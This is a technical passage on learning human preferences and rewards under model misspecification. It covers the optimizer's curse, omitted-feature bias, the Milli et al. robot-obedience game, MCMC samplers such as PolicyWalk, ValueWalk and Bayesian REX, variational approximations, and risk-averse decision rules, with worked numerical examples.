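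Smith and Winkler propose putting a prior on the true values, combining it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. This removes the curse because each posterior mean is the average true value given all the estimates, and the choice depends only on those estimates. The correction lowers high estimates, and it lowers noisy ones most. Suppose that true values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 6 with an error standard deviation of 3. Their posterior means are 4.8 and 4.2, so the first option ranks higher despite its lower estimate.

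The Bayesian correction depends on the prior. With a flat prior, the posterior means equal the raw estimates, so nothing is corrected. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, recommends the correction, but a commenter worried that it still relies on prior estimates and so might mask old mistakes.

Recent experiments with language models give the correction mixed support. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round the system tried four rewrites and kept the best if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scaling down the winners' measured advantages according to the estimated noise worked well for single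 rounds, reducing the average error from 5.0 points to 0.6 with 16 questions. But over whole runs, a rule based on posterior means did not produce better instructions than keeping whichever version scored higher.

In all these cases the errors are random, and more data would reduce them. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that misspecification produces the same disappointment even with unlimited data. In their example, the outcome of a treatment rises linearly with its intensity t, peaks just before t = 1, and drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a line through the origin. If the outcome peaks at 1 when t = 0.99, the fitted line is 0.995t, which typically misses the true outcome by only about 0.06 over the whole range. The analyst chooses t = 1, expects an outcome of 0.995 and gets 0. Refitting to fresh data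 gives the same line, so the second fit appears to confirm the first.

Class L is a milder version of this example. With ratings from 0 to 1, the planner expects a utility of 3.75 from dose 3 and gets −3. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse doesn't help, because it accounts only for errors that have positive probability under the posterior.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a method that researchers use to assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. In a simulation where no assignment could do better than chance, the method estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugees ranged from 22% to 75%. The method could have produced those estimates whether or not the gains were real. One of the teams that Bastani and colleagues criticise has since estimated its gains without relying on a fitted model. The planner could do the equivalent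 by asking the agronomist about dose 3, where a typical answer would be 13.5 standard deviations below the prediction.

### Credit for the wrong cause

When the formula lacks a feature, the weights on the remaining features change to make up for it. Suppose an expert's true utility is θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂, the formula contains only φ₁, and the data are ratings with Gaussian noise. The weight that minimises the average squared error is

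θ₁* = θ₁ + θ₂ E[φ₁φ₂] / E[φ₁²]

The second term is the part of φ₂'s effect that is attributed to φ₁. In the fertiliser example, φ₁ is the dose, φ₂ is its square and θ₂ is −1, which gives the earlier formula for θ* in class L. The slope of the line combines the agronomist's liking for fertiliser with their dislike of too much of it.

The credit can be large enough to reverse a preference. Suppose the agronomist's utility function has a weight of 1 on crop yield and −2 on chemical runoff, but the formula includes only yield. In the fields the agronomist has rated, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The fitted weight on yield is then 1 − 2 × 0.8, or −0.6, so the planner concludes that the agronomist dislikes high yields. This is a useful rule of thumb in fields like the rated ones, where high yields usually come with runoff, but on flat land with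 no runoff it leads the planner to choose the lowest yield.

The same thing can happen if the formula contains the right feature along with irrelevant ones. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes that a comparison between two options conveys at most one bit of information, so a learning algorithm can explain it by any feature the preferred options happen to share. The paper proposes asking people for a short reason with each comparison, and in its experiments this significantly reduced such mistakes. A reason can direct credit to the right feature if the system already observes that feature. If the agronomist mentioned runoff but nobody had measured it, someone would still have to add it to the formula.

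### A robot that can disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how different point estimates behave when the model is wrong. In the paper's game, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions in each round. The robot observes the order and the features of every action, then takes whichever action its algorithm selects. The reward is a weighted sum of the features of the action taken. The person knows the weights, but the robot can learn about them only from the orders. Rounds are independent, so the robot's action doesn't affect later ones.

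The person gives orders by Boltzmann choice and therefore sometimes orders an inferior action. The simulations used 10 actions and 10 features, with weights and features drawn from independent standard normal distributions. The choice precision was 0.5, which Milli and colleagues write as β = 2 because they divide by β instead of multiplying. They recorded how often the robot obeyed and how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeys, which they call the autonomy advantage.

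Theorem 1 in the paper applies the posterior-mean result to this game. The best possible robot acts on the posterior mean, and in every round it earns at least as much on average as an obedient robot, because it disobeys only when it expects to gain. Milli and colleagues also prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. These guarantees require the prior, the features and the choice model to be correct.

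Calculating the posterior mean can take a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also studied a robot that acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate. After one order this estimate doesn't exist, because scaling up the weights always makes the order more probable. If the designer sets a large enough limit on the size of the weights, the robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that action the best (Theorem 4). It also follows the first order whenever a robot using any other estimate would. Robots that use the posterior mean or the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate may refuse, since a strong prior can outweigh a single order.

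Some actions are not the single best choice under any weights. If three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the middle one always loses to one of the others or ties with both. A robot that picks the best action under its estimate will not carry out an order for the middle one, however often the person repeats it. The person may want the middle action for a good reason that the features don't capture.

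Theorem 5 covers the case where the designer assumes the wrong choice precision. Only the product of the precision and the weights affects the person's choices, so a designer who assumes twice the true precision gets maximum-likelihood weights half as large. Halving every weight does not change which action is best, so the maximum-likelihood robot behaves exactly as it would with the right precision. The posterior-mean robot may behave differently, because the prior fixes the scale of the weights and the precision determines how much the orders count relative to the prior.

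In a small example, a robot's prior gives an 80% chance that a person likes some feature, with a weight of 1, and a 20% chance that they dislike it, with a weight of −1. The person has twice ordered an option without the feature when the alternative had it. If the robot assumes a precision of 1, the odds become 1.85 to 1 that the person dislikes the feature, and the robot avoids it. If it assumes a precision of 0.5, the odds are only 0.68 to 1, and it keeps choosing the feature. The maximum-likelihood estimate is −1 in both cases, but this robustness is narrow, because Theorem 5 assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann formula and that only the robot's assumed precision is wrong.

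### Missing and surplus features

Milli and colleagues then gave the maximum-likelihood robot the wrong number of features. When it had extra features that didn't affect the reward, it obeyed more often than it would have with the right features. It still did better than an obedient robot, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum possible. When it was missing features, it disobeyed more often than with the right ones and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

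The features in these simulations were independent, so omitting one could not systematically distort the weight estimated for another, as omitting runoff did for yield. The robot lost reward because it ignored features the person considered when giving orders. Correlated features could make the losses larger or smaller, depending on whether the correlations still held when the robot acted.

These experiments do not compare the maximum-likelihood robot with one that keeps the whole posterior. Theorem 1 can't replace that comparison, because it assumes the robot has the right features. In this game the reward is linear in the weights, so a robot that averaged over the whole posterior would make the same choices as one that used the posterior mean. It would also lack the same features as the maximum-likelihood robot, though its prior might make it more cautious after a few orders.

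Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. It calculates the maximum-likelihood weights from each order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. By Theorem 4 they should, unless no weights could make that action the best. The robot starts to act on its own estimates if the share of matches is close to one, but assumes that features are missing and keeps obeying if the share is clearly lower. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot, and when no features were missing, it did just as well after the first ten orders. Milli and colleagues know of no similarly simple check for a robot that uses the posterior mean.

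The check works best when many features are missing. If the robot has only one feature, at most two of the ten actions can be best, the ones with the highest and lowest values, so it will soon receive an order that it cannot explain. But with nine of the ten features, it can explain any order, because ten actions with nine independent, continuously varying features almost always allow some set of weights that makes any chosen action the best. The check would therefore fail to detect a single missing feature in the game that Milli and colleagues simulated, whatever its weight. Other tests for a missing value use more than one order at a time.

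### When a wrong reward function does little harm

Some systems are less sensitive to missing features. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which one learner, the leader, sets the conditions under which another, the follower, pursues its own reward. In a simulated building with eight zones, the leader sets insulation and airflow, and the follower controls heating and cooling. The leader cannot observe the follower's reward function, so it fits a point estimate of that function to the follower's behaviour and uses the estimate to predict how the follower will respond to changes.

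Kusaka and colleagues made the reward formula wrong in several ways and measured the leader's return. Returns are negative in this task, so values closer to zero are better. With the right features, their method scored −129.6. A version that ignored the follower's reactions scored −153.2.

| Change to the reward formula | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Omit products of different zones' temperatures, which affect the true reward | −128.4 to −129.5 |
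| Fix three weights that the data barely inform at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Add two features that have no effect | −131.8 |
| Add five features that have no effect | −130.9 |
| Fix the three largest temperature weights at their true values | −141.4 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of about 1 to 2.5. Each condition also had only three or five runs (the paper gives both figures). Omitting relevant features did no measurable harm, and the largest loss came from fixing weights at their correct values. Kusaka and colleagues attribute that loss to restricting which weights the method could update. The true weights also make the reward very steep, and elsewhere in the paper this steepness caused a comparison method that knew the true reward to get stuck in poor solutions. The method therefore could have outperformed that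 comparison without the wrong reward function being more accurate than the right one.

Omitting features probably did more damage in the obedience game because the two systems use their estimates differently. The leader in the building only needs to predict how the follower will react, and a wrong reward function can predict this well if it reproduces the follower's behaviour under similar conditions. Kusaka and colleagues score the leader by its own return, not by how well the follower's wishes are met. Milli and colleagues' robot acts on the person's behalf, so it does not try to achieve anything its estimate leaves out.

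## Sampling the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo

To use every plausible utility function instead of a single estimate, a planner has to represent the whole posterior. In class L the posterior is a normal distribution, so two numbers describe it. Most posteriors over utility functions have no such formula, so the planner uses a long list of samples in which each region of parameter values appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The average utility of a dose across the samples estimates its expected utility, and the share of samples that rank dose A above dose B estimates the posterior probability that the expert prefers A.

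### The constant in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule divides by P(data), which is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

P(data) = ∫ P(data | θ) P(θ) dθ

With one unknown weight, a computer can evaluate the likelihood at 100 values of θ and add up the results. With ten weights and 100 values of each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about three million years.

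The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this calculation because it only ever compares two parameter values. P(data) is the same for both, so it cancels from the ratio of their posterior probabilities:

r = P(data | θ′) P(θ′) / [P(data | θ) P(θ)]

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at some value of θ.
2. Propose a new value θ′ by adding a random step to θ.
3. Calculate r.
4. Move to θ′ if r is at least 1. Otherwise, move with probability r and stay at θ with probability 1 − r.
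5. Record the current value, even if it is the same as the last one, and go back to step 2.

In class L, 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1 give a posterior with a mean of 1.25 and a variance of 0.0075. Suppose the chain is at 1.0 and proposes 1.3. The squared distance from the mean falls from 0.0625 to 0.0025, so r = exp(0.06 / 0.015) = e⁴, or about 55, and the chain always moves there. If it then proposes 1.5, the squared distance returns to 0.0625, so the chain moves with probability r = e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and otherwise records 1.3 again.

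These probabilities make the chain visit each value in proportion to its posterior density. For example, the density at 1.3 is 55 times the density at 1.5. The chain accepts every proposal to move from 1.5 to 1.3 but only one in 55 proposals to move back, so it makes equally many moves in each direction when it spends 55 times as long near 1.3 as near 1.5. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of values, using the ratio of their densities.

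This version of the algorithm assumes that it is as likely to propose a step from θ to θ′ as the reverse step. If it isn't, r must be multiplied by the probability of proposing θ from θ′ divided by the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* draws every proposal from the prior, so this factor cancels the prior and r becomes a ratio of likelihoods. This is convenient when there are few data, but when the posterior is much narrower than the prior, the sampler rejects nearly every proposal.

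### Knowing when a chain has run for long enough

The first values in a chain depend on where it started, so analysts discard them as burn-in. For random mazes and other small decision problems, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* found 10,000 samples sufficient, with 2,000 steps of burn-in. The same paper reports that the starting point was the most important factor in the performance of Ramachandran and Amir's earlier method. This suggests that those chains were not run for long enough, because the influence of the starting point fades as a chain runs.

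How quickly a chain mixes, or loses its dependence on earlier samples, depends on the size of its steps. In class L, with normally distributed steps of standard deviation 0.01, the chain accepts 96% of proposed steps, but each sample is almost the same as the one before, and the chain needs about 75 steps to drift by one posterior standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2, it accepts only about 5% of proposed steps, so most samples repeat the previous one. A standard deviation of 0.2 gives an acceptance rate of 45% and much faster mixing.

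Neighbouring samples are similar, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent draws. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the posterior mean equally well. With an effective sample size of 400, the typical error in the estimated mean is a twentieth of the posterior standard deviation, or about 0.004 in class L.

Another common diagnostic, R̂, requires several chains with different starting points. It compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and a value close to 1 indicates that the chains agree.

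Both diagnostics can miss a whole region of the posterior. Suppose a posterior has two equally probable peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density halfway between them is about 10⁻²² of the density at either peak, so a chain that takes small steps will practically never cross. If every chain starts near 1, R̂ will be close to 1 and the effective sample size will look adequate, although the samples leave out half of the posterior. Starting the chains far apart would reveal the second peak, but the number of chains that ended up at each peak would not show how probable it was.

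### Planning inside the loop

For ratings, calculating r takes a little arithmetic. Demonstrations require more computation because the Boltzmann formula uses Q*, the total future reward from each action if all later actions are optimal. To calculate Q*, an algorithm has to find the best action in every situation under the proposed reward function. If this took one minute per proposal, 10,000 proposals would take about a week. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) notes that even a single solution can take hours or days in complex problems.

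PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, reduces this cost by reusing earlier solutions. It keeps track of the best policy for the current reward function, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The sampler starts from a random reward function and solves the planning problem once. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward function on a grid, which differs slightly from the current one.
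2. Calculate the value of every action under the new rewards, assuming that later actions follow the old policy. With a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards, so this is quick.
3. Check whether any action now beats the one that the policy recommends. If so, update the policy, which usually takes only a few rounds of improvement because the rewards have barely changed.
4. Accept or reject the new reward function by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

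Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect simulated experts, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The mean of the samples was substantially closer to the true rewards than the single reward function returned by an earlier algorithm, and policies based on the mean lost less reward. In a problem with 16 states, scatter plots of the samples closely resembled those of the rewards that would have produced the same behaviour.

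Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the chain mixes quickly under a uniform prior, with the number of steps growing as the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They say this is not really a restriction, since multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. However, this rescaling changes the probabilities in the Boltzmann formula unless the choice precision changes too. With a fixed precision, the condition limits the ratio between the highest and lowest posterior densities, which makes the posterior easy for a chain to explore. The theorem therefore does not guarantee fast mixing when long demonstrations strongly favour a few reward functions.

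### ValueWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the planning problem by reversing the order of the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the values Q* and works out which rewards would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q* in s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If an action has a value of 12, the best action in the next state has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9, the reward must be 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. Computing values from rewards is harder because every state's value depends on the values of other states, so an algorithm has to solve for all of them together.

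At each step, ValueWalk calculates the likelihood from the proposed values and the prior from the resulting rewards. A correction factor accounts for the change from rewards to values, although Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because the calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant values that are still probable.

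Bajgar and colleagues compared the samplers on square grids, where an expert moves from tile to tile. They also tested a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows the seconds of computation per effective sample.

| Sampler | 9 tiles | 36 tiles | 144 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
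| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made PolicyWalk 13 times faster there, and working backwards from values, as ValueWalk does, made sampling another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, so the extra speed did not reduce accuracy.

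The samples from the smallest grid also contain information that a single estimate would lose. The expert started in the top left corner and walked around a dangerous tile, worth −30, to a goal worth 10, where the episode ended. After 50 steps of demonstration, the posterior was concentrated near the true reward for most tiles, but the goal's reward could still be either positive or slightly negative. An expert might head for the goal because it is valuable or because staying anywhere else is unpleasant. In the samples, the goal has a negative reward only when the other tiles do too, a connection that separate credible intervals for each tile would not show.

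For problems with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that calculates the values. In the main experiments, it replaced the average over next states with the single next state recorded in the data, which Bajgar and colleagues call a crude approximation. Sampling took 2 to 19 hours on three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft.

### Bayesian REX

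Bayesian REX avoids planning during sampling by using people's comparisons of whole demonstrations. The likelihood of these comparisons depends only on each demonstration's total reward, so the sampler doesn't need to compute the best possible behaviour.

The method trains a neural network to turn video frames into features. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports that the best features came from training on the comparisons together with self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. The method then freezes the features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It adds up the features over each demonstration once and stores the totals. For every proposed set of weights, it multiplies the stored totals by the weights and applies the Boltzmann formula to each comparison. A dozen demonstrations give at most 66 pairs, so evaluating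 a proposal takes very little time. The method solves a planning problem only after sampling, to choose a policy.

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* reports drawing tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a consumer laptop. The 2020 paper drew 200,000 samples for each posterior and tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games. On three of them, it outperformed T-REX, a similar method that finds only the maximum-likelihood reward function. This is weak evidence that sampling improves play, but the samples also provide a measure of uncertainty, which T-REX does not.

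The speed depends on freezing the features, so the posterior covers uncertainty about their weights but not about the features themselves. If the network never learned to detect an object that matters to the people making the comparisons, none of the 200,000 reward functions will account for it.

### Likelihoods with their own intractable constant

P(data) cancels in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio r because it is the same for every θ. The Boltzmann formula's denominator, the sum of exp(βU) over all the options, changes with θ, so it stays in r.

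Leaving the denominator out of the likelihood can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an expert chooses 100 times between one option with utility θ and another with utility 0, and picks the first 30 times. With β = 1, the full likelihood peaks at θ = log(3/7), or about −0.85, so the expert probably prefers the second option. Without the denominator, the likelihood is exp(30θ), which keeps rising with θ, so the samples would wrongly favor the first option as strongly as the prior allows.

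Ramachandran and Amir treat the likelihood's denominator as a constant when they define the posterior for PolicyWalk, although it depends on the rewards. Adding the same bonus to every state raises every value of Q*, which raises their simplified likelihood even though the bonus would not change an expert's behaviour. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* calls their form of the likelihood "probably the weakest point in this approach". Ramachandran and Amir did not need to omit the denominator, because it has only one term per available action, and Bajgar and colleagues include it.

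In other problems the sum is too long to calculate. If an expert can take four actions at each of 50 steps, a choice model over whole courses of action has about 10³⁰ terms in its denominator. Statisticians call the resulting posterior doubly intractable, because neither P(data) nor the normalizing constant in the likelihood can be computed. Inverse reward design treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence of what the designer wants. It has the same problem, because its denominator sums over every reward function the designer could have written.

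The exchange algorithm is one solution. Write the likelihood as f(y; θ)/Z(θ), where y is the data and Z(θ) is the constant that nobody can calculate. After proposing θ′, the algorithm simulates an artificial data set w from the model at θ′ and replaces r with

f(y; θ′) P(θ′) f(w; θ) / [f(y; θ) P(θ) f(w; θ′)]

Z(θ) and Z(θ′) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so they cancel. The chain still converges to the exact posterior, but the algorithm needs a perfect simulation from the model for every proposal, which can be as hard as calculating the constant.

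### Cheaper approximations

Several faster methods replace exact sampling with an approximation. A Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution there, using the curvature to set the width. This is exact in class L, but if the posterior has two peaks, the approximation describes only one of them.

Variational methods choose a family of simple distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual family treats all parameters as independent, which makes the result too narrow when the posterior correlates them. If two weights have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the approximation's standard deviation for each weight is only 44% of the true value.

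Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect of this trade-off by comparing ValueWalk with AVRIL, a variational method that keeps only a point estimate of Q*. On the nine-tile grid, AVRIL's posteriors for some tiles were far too narrow, and the true rewards of the goal and the dangerous tile were extremely improbable under them. AVRIL also failed to rate the dangerous tile below the others, but this part of the comparison was unfair because only ValueWalk was given the grid's dynamics. A version of AVRIL that was also given the dynamics did not make this mistake.

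On the control tasks, where both methods lacked this knowledge, both came close to the expert's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk did so with fewer. With very few demonstrations in the spacecraft task, AVRIL gave the expert's actions a typical probability of about 0.00005, although only four actions were available. However, AVRIL finished in one to five minutes, while ValueWalk took hours.

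Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics is closer to Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each update moves θ uphill on the logarithm of the posterior and adds random noise:

change in θ = (α/2) × (estimated slope of the log posterior) + noise with variance α

The method estimates the slope from a small random batch of the data, which makes it practical for large neural networks. In class L, with α = 0.001 and the full data, an update from θ = 1.0 moves uphill by 0.017 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. The standard version has no accept-or-reject step, so its accuracy depends on α. At α = 0.001 the long-run variance is about 3% too large, and at α = 0.015 it is twice the correct value. Small batches add further error.

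In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, Villarraga and Daziano (2025) used this sampler with three model classes. They simulated people choosing among three alternatives with five attributes each, where some attributes affect utility nonlinearly. They wanted to know how much of one attribute people would give up for another, such as money for a shorter commute. For each of 100 simulated data sets, they checked whether the 95% credible intervals contained the true average trade-off.

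| Model class | Coverage with 1,000 choices | Coverage with 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula plus neural networks | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Neural network alone | 80.8% | 93.0% |
| Linear formula alone | 74.5% | 62.3% |

The linear formula is misspecified, and its intervals became less reliable with ten times as much data. Coverage for the trade-off it handled worst fell from 60% to 24%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. For a trade-off between two attributes with linear effects, coverage stayed above 90%. In the smaller data sets, predictive accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the linear formula predicted 72.5% of new choices correctly and the combined model 71.0%. With 10,000 choices, the combined model reached 79.0%, while the linear formula barely improved.

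Villarraga and Daziano first fit the linear part of the combined model on its own and only then let the neural networks vary, so that sampling began near a simple explanation of the choices. They did this partly to keep the sampler away from implausible peaks in the posterior. The resulting samples describe the posterior near that starting point and may leave out other explanations that fit the data equally well.

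### Sampling preferences and decision errors together

A sampler can also treat the choice model as uncertain. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* put a prior on the choice precision and sampled it along with the rewards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) extended this to infer the preferences of three language models from their choices in games.

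The games involve contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and harvesting a common resource. The utility formula has four parameters: the weights a model gives to money, to inequality and to the environment, and how it divides the weight on money between itself and its partner. Five more parameters describe decision errors: the choice precision, discounting of later rounds, a tendency to plan only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and occasional random choices. A model that contributes little may give little weight to its partner's money, or it may fail to account for later rounds. Sampling all nine parameters together allows for both explanations. To get the posterior for the preferences alone, Abels and colleagues only had to ignore the other five parameters in each sample.

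They ran four Metropolis–Hastings chains for each combination of model, game and instructions. To help the chains move between separate peaks, they ran short pilot chains and added proposed jumps based on the distances between the regions the pilot chains found. In the earlier example with peaks at −1 and 1, a proposed jump of 2 in either direction would let a chain cross in a single step. They aimed for R̂ below 1.01 and effective sample sizes of at least 400 on two checks in a row, with up to 50,000 recorded draws per chain.

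Abels and colleagues had instructed the language models to hold particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment, so they could compare the inferred preferences with the intended ones. Across the preference parameters, the correlation between intended and inferred values was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The inferred preferences predicted new choices better than the intended ones did, even after the researchers refitted the error parameters to the intended preferences. This suggests that at least some of the differences between the inferred and intended preferences were real departures from the instructions.

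Other results are harder to explain. When the language models were instructed to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.99 in the loss-prevention game but 0.42 in the common-resource game. The models may have followed the instructions less closely in the second game, choices in that game may reveal less about this weight, or the formulas for utility and errors may fit that game badly. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision errors jointly does not uniquely separate them, and that their utility formula limits which motives they can find.

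### The limits of a perfect sampler

Better sampling brings the samples closer to the posterior, but with enough data a misspecified posterior concentrates on θ*, the best member of the wrong class. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang and Blei (2019) compared two errors in prediction. The approximation error is the distance between a variational posterior's predictions and the exact posterior's, and the model error is the distance between the exact posterior's predictions and the true distribution of the data. They proved that, under standard conditions, the approximation error becomes negligible relative to the model error as the data grow. Both posteriors converge on θ*, so their predictions become the same, but the gap between θ* and the true distribution remains.

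Wang and Blei illustrated this with two simulations. In the first, they fitted a model for counts that assumed too little variation, and in the second, they fitted a model with ten topics to documents generated from fifteen. Variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted new data about equally well once the data sets were large enough (about 200 documents in the second simulation). They conclude that people who want better predictions should look for a better model before trying to correct the approximation.

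The theorem concerns large data sets and predictions of new data from the same source, so it doesn't cover small data sets or decisions about options unlike those in the data. The comparison between ValueWalk and AVRIL shows that approximations can matter when there are few data. Wang and Blei add that neither posterior measures uncertainty reliably when the model is misspecified.

In class L, the planner would avoid dose 3 only if θ were negative. After 100 ratings of doses from 0 to 1, each draw from a perfect sampler has less than a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance of being negative. Even if an approximation made the posterior four times too wide, only about 1 draw in 6,500 would be negative. The chains would pass every convergence test, because R̂ and the effective sample size measure how well the samples represent the posterior, and neither depends on the agronomist's true utility for dose 3.

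## Choosing an action from many sampled utility functions

A planner with thousands of sampled utility functions still has to choose one action. It can choose the action with the highest average utility across the samples, but when the utility formula is linear in θ, this is the same as acting on the posterior mean. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot that plans this way ignores the uncertainty it has measured. A risk-averse rule uses the spread of the samples by scoring each action on its poor outcomes.

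### Rules that use the spread

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, simulated a robot that could take a short cut through an area such as long grass, which might hide mud or holes. The robot was uncertain how crossing this area would affect its reward:

| Effect on reward | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
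| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Crossing the grass has an average effect of +5, and going round has an effect of 0 if the extra distance is ignored, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses the grass. Several rules compare the two routes differently. In the formulas below, U(x; θ⁽ⁱ⁾) is the utility of option x under the i-th sample.

**Worst case.** The planner scores each option by its lowest utility in any sample:

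min over i of U(x; θ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Crossing scores −500, so the robot goes round. A single sample can determine the decision, however improbable it is.

**Low quantile.** The planner picks a small share α, such as 5%, and scores an option by

the largest v for which U(x; θ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≥ v in at least a share 1 − α of the samples

Crossing scores −40 at α = 5% but 0 at α = 10%, the same as if the grass were harmless, despite a 5% chance of losing 500. Simeone (2026) proves in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that maximising a low quantile is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a well-chosen set of possibilities. In effect, for each option, the planner discards the share α of samples in which that option does worst before taking the worst case.

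**Conditional value at risk.** This is the average utility over the worst share α of the samples, so it takes account of how bad the discarded cases are. At α = 10%, crossing scores (−500 − 40)/2 = −270. A formula that also works when several samples have the same value is

max over t of [t − (1/α) × average over i of max(0, t − U(x; θ⁽ⁱ⁾))]

In the grass example, t = 0 gives the maximum, 0 − 10 × (0.05 × 500 + 0.05 × 40) = −270. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer this rule to the quantile partly because it is easier to compute. Finding the policy with the best quantile is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, but a standard linear program can find the policy with the best conditional value at risk.

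**Minimax regret.** The regret of an option under one utility function is how much worse it is than the best option under the same function:

R(x, θ) = max over x′ of U(x′; θ) − U(x; θ)

The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Crossing has a regret of up to 500 and going round up to 50, so the robot goes round. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the worst-case rule is too conservative because it can reject an option for doing badly under a utility function that makes every option bad. A low utility increases an option's regret only if another option would have done better. If an option's largest regret is 50, no other option can be more than 50 better under any utility function in the set.

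Intermediate levels of caution are possible too. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study the score

−τ log(average over i of exp(−U(x; θ⁽ⁱ⁾)/τ))

This formula approaches the average utility as τ grows and the worst sampled utility as τ shrinks towards zero. If the utilities are normally distributed, it simplifies to average − variance/(2τ). For other distributions, the simpler formula can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an option has a utility of 1 in eight of ten samples and −1 in the other two. With τ = 0.1, the full formula gives −0.84, but the simpler one gives about −3, well below the worst sample.

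### A cautious choice of dose

The fertiliser example shows what these rules do with the same posterior. Suppose the agronomist has given ten ratings of doses spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the planner uses class Q, which contains the true utility 2d − d². Suppose also that the posterior happens to be centred on the truth, with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −1. Under a flat prior and with σ = 0.5, the variances of θ₁ and θ₂ are about 1.2 and 2.0, and their covariance is −1.5. The standard deviation of the utility of dose d is then

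d × √(1.2 − 3d + 2d²)

This is 0.45 at dose 1 but 9.6 at dose 3, because ten ratings below dose 1 give little information about the curve at higher doses. About a third of the samples rank dose 3 above dose 1. The posterior is normal, so the 5% quantile for each dose is its average utility minus 1.645 standard deviations. To compute the worst case and minimax regret, the planner needs a bounded set of utility functions. Here it uses the smallest region that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

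| Rule | Dose the planner chooses | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1 | 1 |
| Highest 5% quantile | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Highest average over the worst 5% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
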